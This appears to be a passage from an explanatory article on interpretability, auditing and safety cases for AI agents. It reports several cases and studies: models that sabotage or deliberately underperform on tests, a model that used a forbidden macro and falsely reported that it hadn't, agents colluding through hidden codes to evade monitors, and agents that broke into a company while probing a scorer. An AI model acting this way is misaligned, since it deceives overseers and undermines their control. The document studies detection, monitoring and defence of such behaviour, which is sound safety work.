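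The tester's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always recorded the sabotage by the other two, but it got lost among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of bad behaviour. The auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A company in this position would probably gain more from better ways of sorting its traces than from a white-box tool. However, the researchers hadn't trained these models to hide what they were doing.

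Behavioural testing is much harder when a model is concealing something, because a deliberate failure can look exactly like an accidental one in a trace. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

White-box tools are most useful for finding things that affect an agent's behaviour but don't appear in its output. One example is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. If this makes it behave better, the test is a weaker guide to how it will behave in use. NLA explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The figure for real conversations on Anthropic's website was less than 1%.

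Nobody can check directly whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measurement changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered the model away from it. Rewriting test prompts to seem more realistic lowered the measurement or left it about the same. They treat the figures as useful for comparing tests, but not as the probability that the model thinks it is being tested.

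In a test that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model's written reasoning revealed evaluation awareness more often than the NLA did. The researchers had applied the NLA to only 50 tokens from each long response, so it usually missed the passage where the model wrote that it might be in a test.

White-box tools can also suggest a motive for a fault already visible. Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a line saying that it hadn't. Anyone could have caught the false statement by comparing that line with the rest of the script. According to the NLA explanations, the model was also trying to mislead whoever graded the task, which would help an engineer decide what to change in training.

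### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

In some ways, planted faults are probably easier to find with white-box tools than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activations. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may be spread more widely. White-box tools did best on AuditBench's document-trained models, so their results there may overstate how well they would find natural faults.

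Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to admit their faults, whereas a model with an accidental fault may have no tendency to hide it. These contests also give investigators no credit for finding faults that nobody planted.

Most of the natural faults that researchers have traced with NLAs first showed up as strange outputs. For example, Claude unexpectedly changed language, and Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer to a maths problem, such as 48, while its own working repeatedly gave 24. The researchers already suspected that Opus 4.6's training data contained problems with incorrect answers, and the NLA explanations helped them trace the behaviour to that data. In both cases, researchers noticed the fault in the model's outputs, and examining its internals helped to explain it.

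We can't calculate a success rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many natural faults the same tools missed. Rachum and colleagues suggest building future tests from real incident reports and software projects' lists of known bugs. Such faults would be more realistic, but they often depend on details of the original project, which makes them hard to reproduce in a fair contest.

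## What changes when several learned agents work together?

The faults described so far were in a single network. Developers now often divide a task among several agents, and a team can fail even when each member responds sensibly to the information it has.

Suppose one agent in a travel-booking team finds a flight from Madrid and writes "departs 07:00" in the team's shared memory. A second agent reads this as London time, which is an hour behind, and orders the taxi an hour too late. An engineer who examined either agent alone might find nothing to repair, because the note was correct and London time was a reasonable assumption for a customer who lives there. The simplest repair is a rule, outside both networks, that every time in the shared memory must include a time zone.

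Messages and tools can carry a mistake from one agent to another. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that interpretability methods developed for static models have limits in such systems, because a small early error can grow as it passes through later tasks. They want designers to build in ways to trace decisions through the whole system.

### How teams fail

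In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 kinds of failure from a close study of 150 traces and grouped them under system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Their full dataset has more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. Several later papers build on their classification.

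Their annotators agreed well, with a κ of 0.88. This measure corrects for the agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who would agree half the time by chance have to agree 94% of the time to reach 0.88, since (0.94 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.88. Other annotators have found such labels harder to apply. The three annotators in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) used four broad categories derived from the same classification and reached only 0.62 on the main category of each failure.

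Some of these failures are not the fault of any single agent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one group, the agents criticised one another's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. The fault was in the procedure that combined their views, since the majority had made ordinary forecasting errors and the agent that was right had deferred to the majority, which is often sensible.

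In another case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones didn't check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. The team ended up with a confident probability based on little evidence. An engineer could blame the agent that supplied the weak evidence or the one that failed to check it.

The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a finer classification of what can go wrong when one agent hands information to another. Information may be missing, a reference may change meaning, the content may be corrupted, or the receiving agent may be unable to carry out the request. The taxi mistake is a change of meaning. Several of these problems can interact, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label for each failure.

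### Finding the agent and the step

When a team of agents fails, an engineer can start by asking which agent went wrong and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can answer these questions from traces. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 teams of agents.

Zhang and colleagues look for the "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let τ be the original run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ′ be the run that results from correcting agent i's action at step t. The mistake is decisive if

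Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the benchmark blames the earliest.

This definition works less well when a failure has several causes. Suppose a search agent reports a wrong date, and a second agent later makes an unrelated arithmetic error. Either mistake alone would make the answer wrong. If an engineer corrects one and leaves everything else unchanged, the team still fails, so neither mistake is decisive. Zhang and colleagues also allow later actions to change to correct ones. That would remove the arithmetic error too, so the search agent would get all the blame because its mistake came first.

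Three experts spent 84.3 hours annotating failures using the definition, or about 27 minutes per failure. They sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which mistake was the most serious.

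Zhang and colleagues then gave the traces to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had it search each one for the mistake in three ways. The model read the whole trace at once, judged one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages the results over two kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the task.

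| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole trace at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole trace was the best method for finding the agent, but it was worse than guessing at finding the step. The best method for finding the step was only slightly better than guessing. On the longest traces, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy was close to zero.

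The results are more useful if the engineer needs only a rough location. On traces from one of the teams, a carefully designed five-agent system called Magentic-One, reading everything at once came within five steps of the mistake 43.1% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. An engineer would then know which agent to examine first, even though many individual diagnoses were wrong.

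Combining two methods also helped. The model first read the whole trace to choose an agent, then checked only that agent's steps. On Magentic-One's traces, this found the correct step 12.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for checking every step, but it used about 70% more tokens.

#### Newer methods

GPT-4o is now an old model, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. Newer methods also give the model more help. Huo and colleagues describe AgentRx, which writes rules that a correct run should satisfy, checks each step against them, and gives the results to a language model. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on traces of runs that researchers had injected with faults or replayed with changes.

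In 2026, Huo and colleagues still described even the best models as only modestly accurate at finding the failing step. Telling the model which agents can message which others might improve accuracy. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* notes that most existing methods leave this information out. If agent C receives messages only from agent B, a wrong number that reached C in a message must have come through B, and the search can ignore messages between the other agents.

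Perfect accuracy may not be a realistic target, because people don't always agree on the point of failure. In *Repair or Resample?*, all three annotators chose the same one in 73.88% of cases, and at least two did in 95.90%. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later benchmark, accepts a label only after its annotators have discussed the case and agreed unanimously. That makes scoring simpler, but readers can't tell from the final labels which cases were hard.

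Using language models as judges doesn't remove the disagreement. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that different models given the same information can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure. It also notes that faulty runs often finish without an error message, so engineers may not realise there is a failure to investigate.

Rerunning the team after a correction is better evidence than any judge's opinion, but one rerun is not enough. Suppose a team succeeds on 40% of its attempts. After a failure, an engineer corrects a suspicious message and reruns the team from that point, and it succeeds. That could easily have happened without the correction. If the team succeeds in 85 of 100 reruns with the correction and 42 of 100 without it, the message clearly mattered.

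#### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

Traces can support some conclusions about much larger groups of agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the following month.

The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

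Investigators can count participants from records of what each agent did, but the conclusion about motive is less certain because an agent's written reasons may not match the process that produced its actions. The volume is also a problem, since one person spending 30 seconds per item would need nearly 600 hours to read everything on the board once.

### Changing what one agent represents about another

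Traces show what agents send one another, but agents can also coordinate without sending messages. Two robots might divide a warehouse between them by each watching where the other goes. From outside, it can be hard to tell whether they are responding to each other or each has learned to prefer one side.

*Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen et al., 2022) applies concept bottlenecks to teams of agents trained by reinforcement learning. As with a single agent, every decision has to pass through named concepts, but some of these describe the agent's teammates. An engineer can overwrite a concept about a teammate and see whether the team's performance changes.

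Suppose robots A and B normally collect 20 items a minute between them, and A's policy includes the concept "B is on the left". An engineer reverses that concept in A, leaving the real warehouse and B's network unchanged. A now goes to the same side as B, and the total falls to 12 items. The engineer then restores A and reverses B's concept about A, and the total stays at 20. A was adapting to B, but not the other way round. If B later starts behaving differently, A will probably change too, whereas B is unlikely to respond to a change in A.

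The engineer should also reverse a concept that has nothing to do with teammates, in case any wrong value makes the robots perform badly. If reversing the concept that is supposed to describe A changes nothing, B may still be responding to A through information that has leaked into its other concepts.

This method requires a bottleneck and a list of concepts chosen in advance. Most LLM agents have neither, so researchers have used probes to look for hidden coordination among them.

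### Combining probes to detect collusion

Agents that cooperate against their operator may hide their collusion in messages that look harmless. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the agents' activations reveal it. The paper's framework, HELIOS, puts a probe on every agent and combines the readings into one score for the group.

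Under one definition, a group of agents is colluding if its members have communicated, directly or through others, and all take a harmful action. Ideally, the definition would also require that the communication caused the action. It omits this because checking it would mean rerunning the agents without the messages, which isn't always possible.

#### The tests

Rose and colleagues also built a benchmark, NARCBench. Its main tasks use committees of four agents that discuss a choice and vote. In the colluding runs, some agents first receive a private channel and instructions to steer the vote while hiding their cooperation. The control runs have no colluders. The 50 scenarios cover 17 subject areas, such as medicine and finance.

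The researchers trained a linear probe on activations from these committees to separate colluding agents from honest ones. They then tested it, without further training, on two other sets of tasks. One set covers six quite different situations, including sabotaged code reviews, stock manipulation and slanted news reports.

The other is a blackjack game with four players, two of whom collude using a secret code they agree on before play begins. One counts cards and hides the count in ordinary table talk, and the other uses it to decide how much to bet. The agents invent a new code for each of the 20 colluding games, and another 20 games without collusion serve as controls.

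This task is designed to hide collusion from anyone who reads only the conversation. Language models that read the transcripts couldn't tell the colluding games from the others unless they saw examples of codes used for collusion. Even with examples from the probe's training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games.

#### From agent scores to a group score

The monitor usually doesn't know which agents might be colluding. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more. Fifty agents can form about 1.1 quadrillion, so testing each possible group separately would be hopeless. Rose and colleagues instead compare five ways of combining the evidence:

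- The maximum takes the score of the most suspicious agent.
- The split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. It assumes that the monitor knows how many agents are colluding.
- The asymmetry probe is a classifier that uses the average of the scores and how unevenly they are spread.
- Activation alignment measures how similar the agents' full lists of activations are to one another.
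- Sorted concatenation puts the agents in order of suspicion, joins their activations into one long list and trains a classifier on it.

Suppose four agents score 3, 2, 0 and −1. The maximum is 3. The split is also 3, because the top two average 2.5 and the bottom two average −0.5. Rose and colleagues show how to interpret the split if the scores have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

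log Λ = (split)² / (2σ²)

With σ = 1, this is 9/2 = 4.5, so Λ is about 90. The scores are about 90 times as likely under the best-fitting model with a colluding pair as under the best-fitting model without one. This ratio overstates the evidence for collusion because the formula uses the same scores to select the pair.

No single way of combining scores is best for every kind of collusion. Suppose a team has five agents, and each honest agent's score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For two sets of scores, the table gives the probability that a team of honest agents would produce a maximum or a sum at least as high. These probabilities are calculated from the example's assumptions and are not experimental results.

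| Scores | Maximum this high by chance | Sum this high by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.016% | 3.7% |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 29% | 0.04% |

Taking the maximum of the five agents' scores makes it easy to detect one very suspicious agent, whereas adding the scores dilutes that signal with noise from the other four. When all five agents are slightly suspicious, the sum is unusually high but the maximum is not. Rose and colleagues make a similar argument about scores over time. They argue that a monitor should use its highest score from the whole run if an agent colludes rarely but obviously, and the sum of its scores if the agent colludes constantly but faintly.

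#### The results

The researchers report AUROC (AUC in earlier sections). Pairing each of the 20 colluding blackjack games with each of the 20 control games gives 400 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.99 means the colluding game scores higher in about 396 of them.

On blackjack, the best method for each of the four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. This is impressive because the probe had learned only from committees and the transcripts revealed so little. But the best method differed between models and tasks, and the researchers identified it after seeing the results. An engineer setting up a monitor would have to choose a method beforehand.

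A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. On the six other kinds of task, with the alarm for Llama-3.1-70B set to go off in only 1% of control runs, the best method caught 38% of the colluding runs. On blackjack, activation alignment caught every colluding run at the same setting. But there were only 20 control games, so a single false alarm would already be a rate of 5%, and confirming a rate of 1% would take a much larger test.

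The high scores may have another explanation. Unlike the honest agents, the colluding agents had been instructed to collude and had used a private channel. The probe may partly detect the effects of those instructions, which wouldn't be present if agents began to collude on their own.

Rose and colleagues therefore tried the probes on collusion that nobody had requested. They used a setting designed by Shi and colleagues, in which two agents judge each other's work. A bug prevented the agents from sending enough information for a proper check, but they approved the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. The agents wrote something that revealed coordination in only 2 of those 229 rounds.

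| Method | AUROC without instructions to collude |
|---|---|
| Sorted concatenation | 0.728 |
| Activation alignment | 0.638 |
| Split | 0.512 |
| Asymmetry probe | 0.495 |
| Maximum | 0.490 |

The three methods that use only the agents' suspicion scores did no better than chance. The two that use full activations found some signal, but too little for a reliable alarm. A low score from a collusion probe may also have been correct, since Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have judged the work badly without meaning to collude.

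Agents might also behave differently if they know about the monitor. Rose and colleagues cite a study by Das and colleagues in which the probes still ranked colluding runs above honest ones after the agents learned about it, but the number of runs that crossed a fixed alarm threshold sometimes fell sharply. Engineers would need to set the threshold using agents that know about the monitor.

#### False alarms in large groups

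False alarms become more common as a team grows. If each of 50 agents has an independent 1% chance of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a clean run is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

To bring this down to 1%, the engineer has to reduce each agent's rate to about 0.02%. With normally distributed noise, that means raising the threshold from 2.33 to about 3.54 standard deviations. A colluding agent whose score averages 3 would cross the lower threshold about 75% of the time, but the higher one only about 29%. A probe that works well on one agent may therefore be much less useful in a large team, although these calculations don't describe any particular system.

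Real agents are unlikely to make independent errors, because many teams use copies of the same model and the copies read the same messages. An unusual but harmless topic could raise all their scores together. Fewer clean runs would then trigger alarms, but in those that did, several agents might trigger them at once, which would look much like collusion.

Checking the same agents repeatedly creates a similar problem. HELIOS includes a method for accumulating evidence over time. In its simplest form, the monitor starts with a value of 1 and, after each turn, multiplies it by how many times more likely the new reading is under collusion than without it. In a clean run, the expected value stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the value ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If every reading is twice as likely under collusion, the value reaches 64 after six turns and 128 after seven,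 so an alarm set at 100 goes off on the seventh. The guarantee depends on knowing accurately how readings behave in clean runs, and Rose and colleagues leave large-scale tests to future work.

### When the agents come from different suppliers

HELIOS needs activations from every agent it scores. A company can collect them from open models it runs on its own computers, but a team may also include agents rented from suppliers who return only text and tool calls. For those agents, the company has only traces.

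Partial access may still help, depending on how the monitor combines its scores. Suppose a team has five agents, the operator can read activations from three, and any pair is equally likely to collude. Of the ten possible pairs, the operator can see both members in three, one member in six, and neither in one. A monitor that uses the highest score from any single agent could in principle detect a suspicious agent in nine of the ten cases, while a method that has to compare both colluders would work in only three.

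Different models also need different probes, because a direction found in one model's activations has no fixed meaning in another's. The two models' activations may also differ in length, so activation alignment can't compare them directly. Rose and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model they tested. To combine probes in a mixed team, an engineer would have to put their scores on a common scale, for example by measuring how far each agent's score is from its average during honest work.

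A supplier could run a probe itself and send the customer only the score, without revealing the model's weights or activations. Google already runs probes on Gemini to look for cyberattacks, so the computation is practical. But the customer would have to trust the supplier's probe or test it with planted faults. The supplier would also need to tell the customer when it updates the model, since that could shift the scores and make the customer's alarm threshold wrong.

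If suppliers won't provide this, the operator can restrict what the suppliers' agents do. Rose and colleagues recommend designing systems so that collusion remains detectable. For instance, an operator might let a rented agent search for flights but let only an agent with readable activations approve payments. The rented agent could still mislead the approving agent, so the operator would also have to record every message between them.

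## Can inspectability support a safety case for deployment?

A company can restrict what its agents do, monitor their activations and record their messages, and still not know whether the agents are safe enough to release. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind a release decision so that other people can check it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. AI developers adopted the idea much more recently, and must decide how much of a case can rest on what engineers find inside a model.

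### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence establishes a fact, such as the result of a test. An argument explains why that fact supports the claim.

Suppose a company wants to release an agent that books travel. Its main claim is that, on 20 named websites, the agent won't spend a customer's money without approval. The company splits this into two smaller claims: the agent rarely attempts an unapproved payment, and a probe on its activations blocks nearly all of those attempts. As evidence for the second claim, the company reports that the probe caught 98 of 100 attempts by agents that engineers had trained to overspend. The company argues that the probe would respond to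 real attempts much as it did to these planted ones.

Safety engineers call a reason for doubting a case a defeater, and a good case states its defeaters. Here, all 100 attempts might have happened on pages in a single format, which would be a serious defeater given how much a change of format weakened the web agent's probe. The company could test the probe on other formats or limit its claim to the format it tested.

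A safety case can easily leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks. The template supports the claim that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" directly with evidence, so a reader gets test results without an explanation of why they would rule out an attack that nobody has thought of.

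Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, took a fragment of the same template with seven components and asked how sure a developer would have to be of each one. If the components are independent and all of them have to hold, a developer who wants 95% confidence in the overall claim needs a confidence c in each component such that

c⁷ = 0.95, which gives c ≈ 0.993

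Being 95% sure of each of seven components would give only about 70% confidence overall. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% confidence in each component to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about future events, and a full case has far more than seven components. They add that confidence might improve if several different arguments supported the same claim. Internal evidence could help, because it can support a claim in a different way from behavioural tests.

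### Where internal evidence can enter

The most ambitious use of internal evidence is to show that a model doesn't have a particular fault. Engineers can already do this for some faults in a small decision tree, but not in a large language model. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Developers can currently find a jailbreak only by trying it. Amodei also says companies avoid using AI in many safety-critical settings because they can't fully set the limits on its behaviour.

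Internal evidence can also help explain a test result. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes a test of misaligned behaviour on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0%. When researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the score rose to 8%. In a safety case, this would be a defeater for the original 0%. The 8% doesn't measure how the model behaves in real use either, and the developer would still need the usual comparison with random directions. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, cites the experiment in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) as a case where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

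A third use is to detect trouble while an agent is working. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI runs classifiers on its models' activations at every token the models write. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

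Detection makes an agent safer only if someone can act on it in time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the worst case, this takes about an hour, during which an agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions. That delay might be acceptable for an agent writing code in a sealed environment, but it would be far too long for one that makes payments.

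Diagnosis and retraining usually take much longer than an hour, so a claim that engineers can correct a fault in time will tend to depend on whether they can stop the agent or return to an older version. Interpretability can then help them decide whether a repaired agent is safe to restart.

### Anthropic's sketch of an interpretability case

In 2024, Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. ASL-4 is a level in the company's safety policy for models that might be able to cause a catastrophe. The sketches describe hypothetical evidence that a future developer would like to have and discuss whether it would be enough. One relies mainly on interpretability.

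The imaginary developers can't rule out that their model could sabotage their work, undermine their checks or hide its behaviour during tests. They therefore claim that the model can't sabotage their work or undermine their checks without setting off a monitor on its features, and that it can't behave differently in tests and in real use without being caught.

1. **Find suspicious features.** The developers train SAEs or similar tools on every layer and look for features related to deception, secret agendas and harmful plans. A weaker model, which they don't suspect of sabotage, helps to label the features. They also prompt or steer the main model to misbehave and record which features become active.
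2. **Sort them by seriousness.** A feature for deception might be of moderate concern, because it matters only if it is often active in some context. A feature for intending to carry out a harmful plan would be of high concern. It should be so rare in harmless use that a single activation justifies ending the session.
3. **Monitor them in use.** If a high-concern feature becomes active, software ends the session, and researchers study the transcript if the user's privacy agreement allows it. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.
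4. **Check that the model isn't behaving differently in tests.** Before a test, the developers tell the model either that this is a test or that it is talking to a real person with nobody monitoring. They steer features related to truth so that the model acts as if it believes the statement. If the model has been hiding an ability, it should do better when it believes that nobody is watching.
5. **Validate the monitor.** The developers try it on three model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. Suspicious features have to be active every time one of these models does something harmful, and inactive in harmless situations. Switching the features off has to prevent the harmful behaviour.
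6. **Test the whole procedure as a game.** A red team builds faulty models, and a blue team tries to catch them. The red team knows the blue team's procedure but not which features it monitors.

Training pressure can make internal monitors less reliable, so the sketch forbids developers from using any of these features in a training objective. It acknowledges that this rule could exclude training that turns out to be useful, and that a weaker rule might be enough. A company that trained a model with probes as rewards, as Prasad and colleagues did, would at least need separate measurements for its safety case.

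#### Features that the developers might miss

A monitor can't respond to a feature that the SAE never learned. The sketch approaches this problem through backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. The developers measure how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor and how many an SAE needs to learn a feature.

Suppose it takes 200 examples to plant a backdoor in a model and 50 for an SAE to learn a feature. If the developers train the SAE on a random sample of comfortably more than a quarter of the data, the sample should contain enough examples of any backdoor for the SAE to learn the feature behind it. The developers then assume that a natural fault needs at least as many examples as one planted on purpose. This assumption is plausible, but the whole argument depends on it. The author also warns that the experiment might require an impractical number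 of examples or features.

#### False alarms and unstable features

The author says none of the sketches fully succeeds. One difficulty is that a feature for harmful plans may also be active when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. If a high-concern feature is wrongly active in only 1 of every 100,000 sessions, a model that handles a million sessions a day would set off about ten false alarms on its first day. Under the sketch's rule, the developers might then have to withdraw a harmless model. They could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would miss more real plans.

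Features may also change their meaning during a long task, as the model adapts to what it has read. This would be a particular problem for agents, because a monitor that works at step 5 might fail at step 500. A harmful plan might also depend on how several features interact, even if each is harmless by itself. The paper suggests that developers might then have to monitor circuits instead.

The check in step 4 could also mislead because steering a truth feature might produce activations so unusual that the model detects something odd or behaves strangely for an unrelated reason. A developer who saw no difference between the two conditions would still need evidence that the steering had worked as intended.

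Another of the three sketches, on AI control, assumes that the model may be malign and relies on limiting the harm it could do. Internal evidence has a smaller role here. The developers train a probe to distinguish the model's activations in artificial tests from those in real use. If the probe does badly, that is some evidence that the tests are realistic, but good performance is harder to interpret because the probe may rely on a difference that the model itself couldn't use.

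### How much three successful trials would establish

Suppose the monitor catches the fault in all three model organisms. The figures below are arithmetic and don't come from Anthropic. If the monitor's true detection rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of three detections in a row is p³. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p³ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.37

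A monitor that misses nearly two-thirds of faults would have about a 5% chance of passing the test. If a monitor detects all n faults in a test, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 0.05 to the power 1/n.

| Detections in a row | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

To show a detection rate of 99%, the developers would need 299 successes in a row. If the monitor missed one fault, they would need 473 trials in total, with no other misses.

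The detection rate is part of the claim, and the 95% is the developers' confidence in that claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose past record suggests that such forecasts are right 95% of the time. With only three successes, a developer can have high confidence only in a weak claim. By the same method, three successes support a detection rate of 99% with only about 3% confidence.

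Running 299 trials wouldn't be enough if they were too similar. Engineers who train 299 copies of a model on the same faulty data have mostly repeated one trial. AuditBench's 56 models had only 14 different faults. A monitor might likewise catch thousands of harmful actions by three model organisms and still miss a fourth kind of fault.

The trials also have to represent the faults that could arise in practice. Anthropic's sketch uses the model organisms that developers consider most plausible, but real misalignment might arise through another mechanism, and a larger sample would not correct for this. Similarly, if the blue team in the red-blue game loses a round, improves its method and then wins the next twenty, it may have learned to catch only the sort of model that this red team builds.

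A developer could instead make a weaker claim, such as that the monitor catches most attempts of certain known kinds, and rely on other safeguards for the rest. This argument is much easier to support, but the safety case then depends on how well the safeguards work together.

### Interpretability as one layer among several

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues for this more limited use of interpretability. He doesn't expect current research approaches, with or without interpretability, to produce highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems. According to a summary of the essay, his main reasons are that interpretability methods make mistakes, researchers have no correct answer to check the results against, and it is hard to prove that a model contains no deception.

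These objections also matter for current models. A safety case that uses internals to rule out deception depends on engineers finding no deceptive mechanism. If they do find one, they can test it by intervention, but if they find nothing, they have nothing to intervene on and may have looked in the wrong place.

In the comments under *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation had yet accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model it was meant to explain. Readers also disagreed about what it would mean to "understand" 99.9% of a model, since an SAE's features can carry information that isn't in their labels.

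Nanda still sees a role for interpretability. He thinks people have held behavioural methods to a stricter standard than interpretability, and that neither is highly reliable. Each can reveal faults that the other misses. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes himself as "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work, and he wants a portfolio of measures that each add some confidence.

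The usual reply is that layers help little if they fail together. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions. A monitor that reads traces misses 100, and a probe also misses 100. If their misses are unrelated, the probe should catch 90 of the actions the monitor missed, and only 10 will get through. If 80 of the actions they miss are the same, those 80 will get through, and adding the probe will have made little difference. Ariane 5's backup unit failed along with the main one because both ran the same software.

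Commenters on Nanda's essay had a version of this dispute. One compared safeguards to the advantage a person has over a chess engine that starts without its queen. Another replied that the engine had trained for ordinary chess, whereas a superintelligent system would have learned about interpretability and other safeguards and could plan around them. If that is right, several safeguards could fail at once for the same reason. Current agents may be much less able to plan around safeguards, but a safety case would have to support that claim separately.

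For known faults, developers can measure the overlap by running both monitors on the same planted faults and counting the cases that both miss. They also have to check how the monitors are connected. In OpenAI's system, as Help Net Security describes it, the classifiers decide which activity to pass to the automated investigators. The investigators can dismiss false alarms, but they can't catch activity that the classifiers miss. To catch that activity, OpenAI would need to send the investigators a random sample of unflagged activity or have a separate monitor.

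### What developers have argued in practice

In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work or otherwise contribute to a catastrophe. According to the executive summary of METR's review (2025), the report concluded that this risk was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's policy didn't yet require such a report for this model, so the company produced it partly for practice.

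*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* explains that Anthropic didn't call it a safety case because the term might imply that the company had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance, when it had only estimated the existing risk. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, adds that other industries can support their safety cases with decades of failure statistics, which AI developers don't have.

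#### Why three large arguments became dozens of small ones

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how the plan for the report changed. Bowman's team had hoped to make three largely independent arguments, any one of which might have been enough: the model wasn't capable of catastrophic sabotage, it didn't intend to commit any, and the company would catch it if it tried.

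None of the arguments was strong enough. The argument about capability failed because current models can already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. The argument about intentions nearly worked, and interpretability could contribute to it. Bowman was fairly convinced that the model had no hidden malign goals, but he couldn't rule out a rare conversation that pushed it into acting as a different, misaligned character. The argument about catching bad behavior failed because no leading developer had all the monitoring and response systems it would need.

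The team instead described nine ways the model could take a decisive step towards catastrophe, such as stealing its own weights or tampering with safety research. It then defended a few dozen small claims and explained how they combined to make each pathway unlikely. This argument is easier to check than one sweeping claim about the model's intentions. However, the nine pathways have to represent all the important ones, and the team spent part of its time arguing about that list.

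Most of the work concerned things other than the model's internals, such as who would notice a strange action, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. The team spoke to hundreds of people about these questions. It found that an overlooked problem with file permissions mattered to two or three pathways, and that an interpretability method it hadn't been prioritising could make part of the case much stronger. The exercise took about six months, so the report came out well after the model's release in May 2025.

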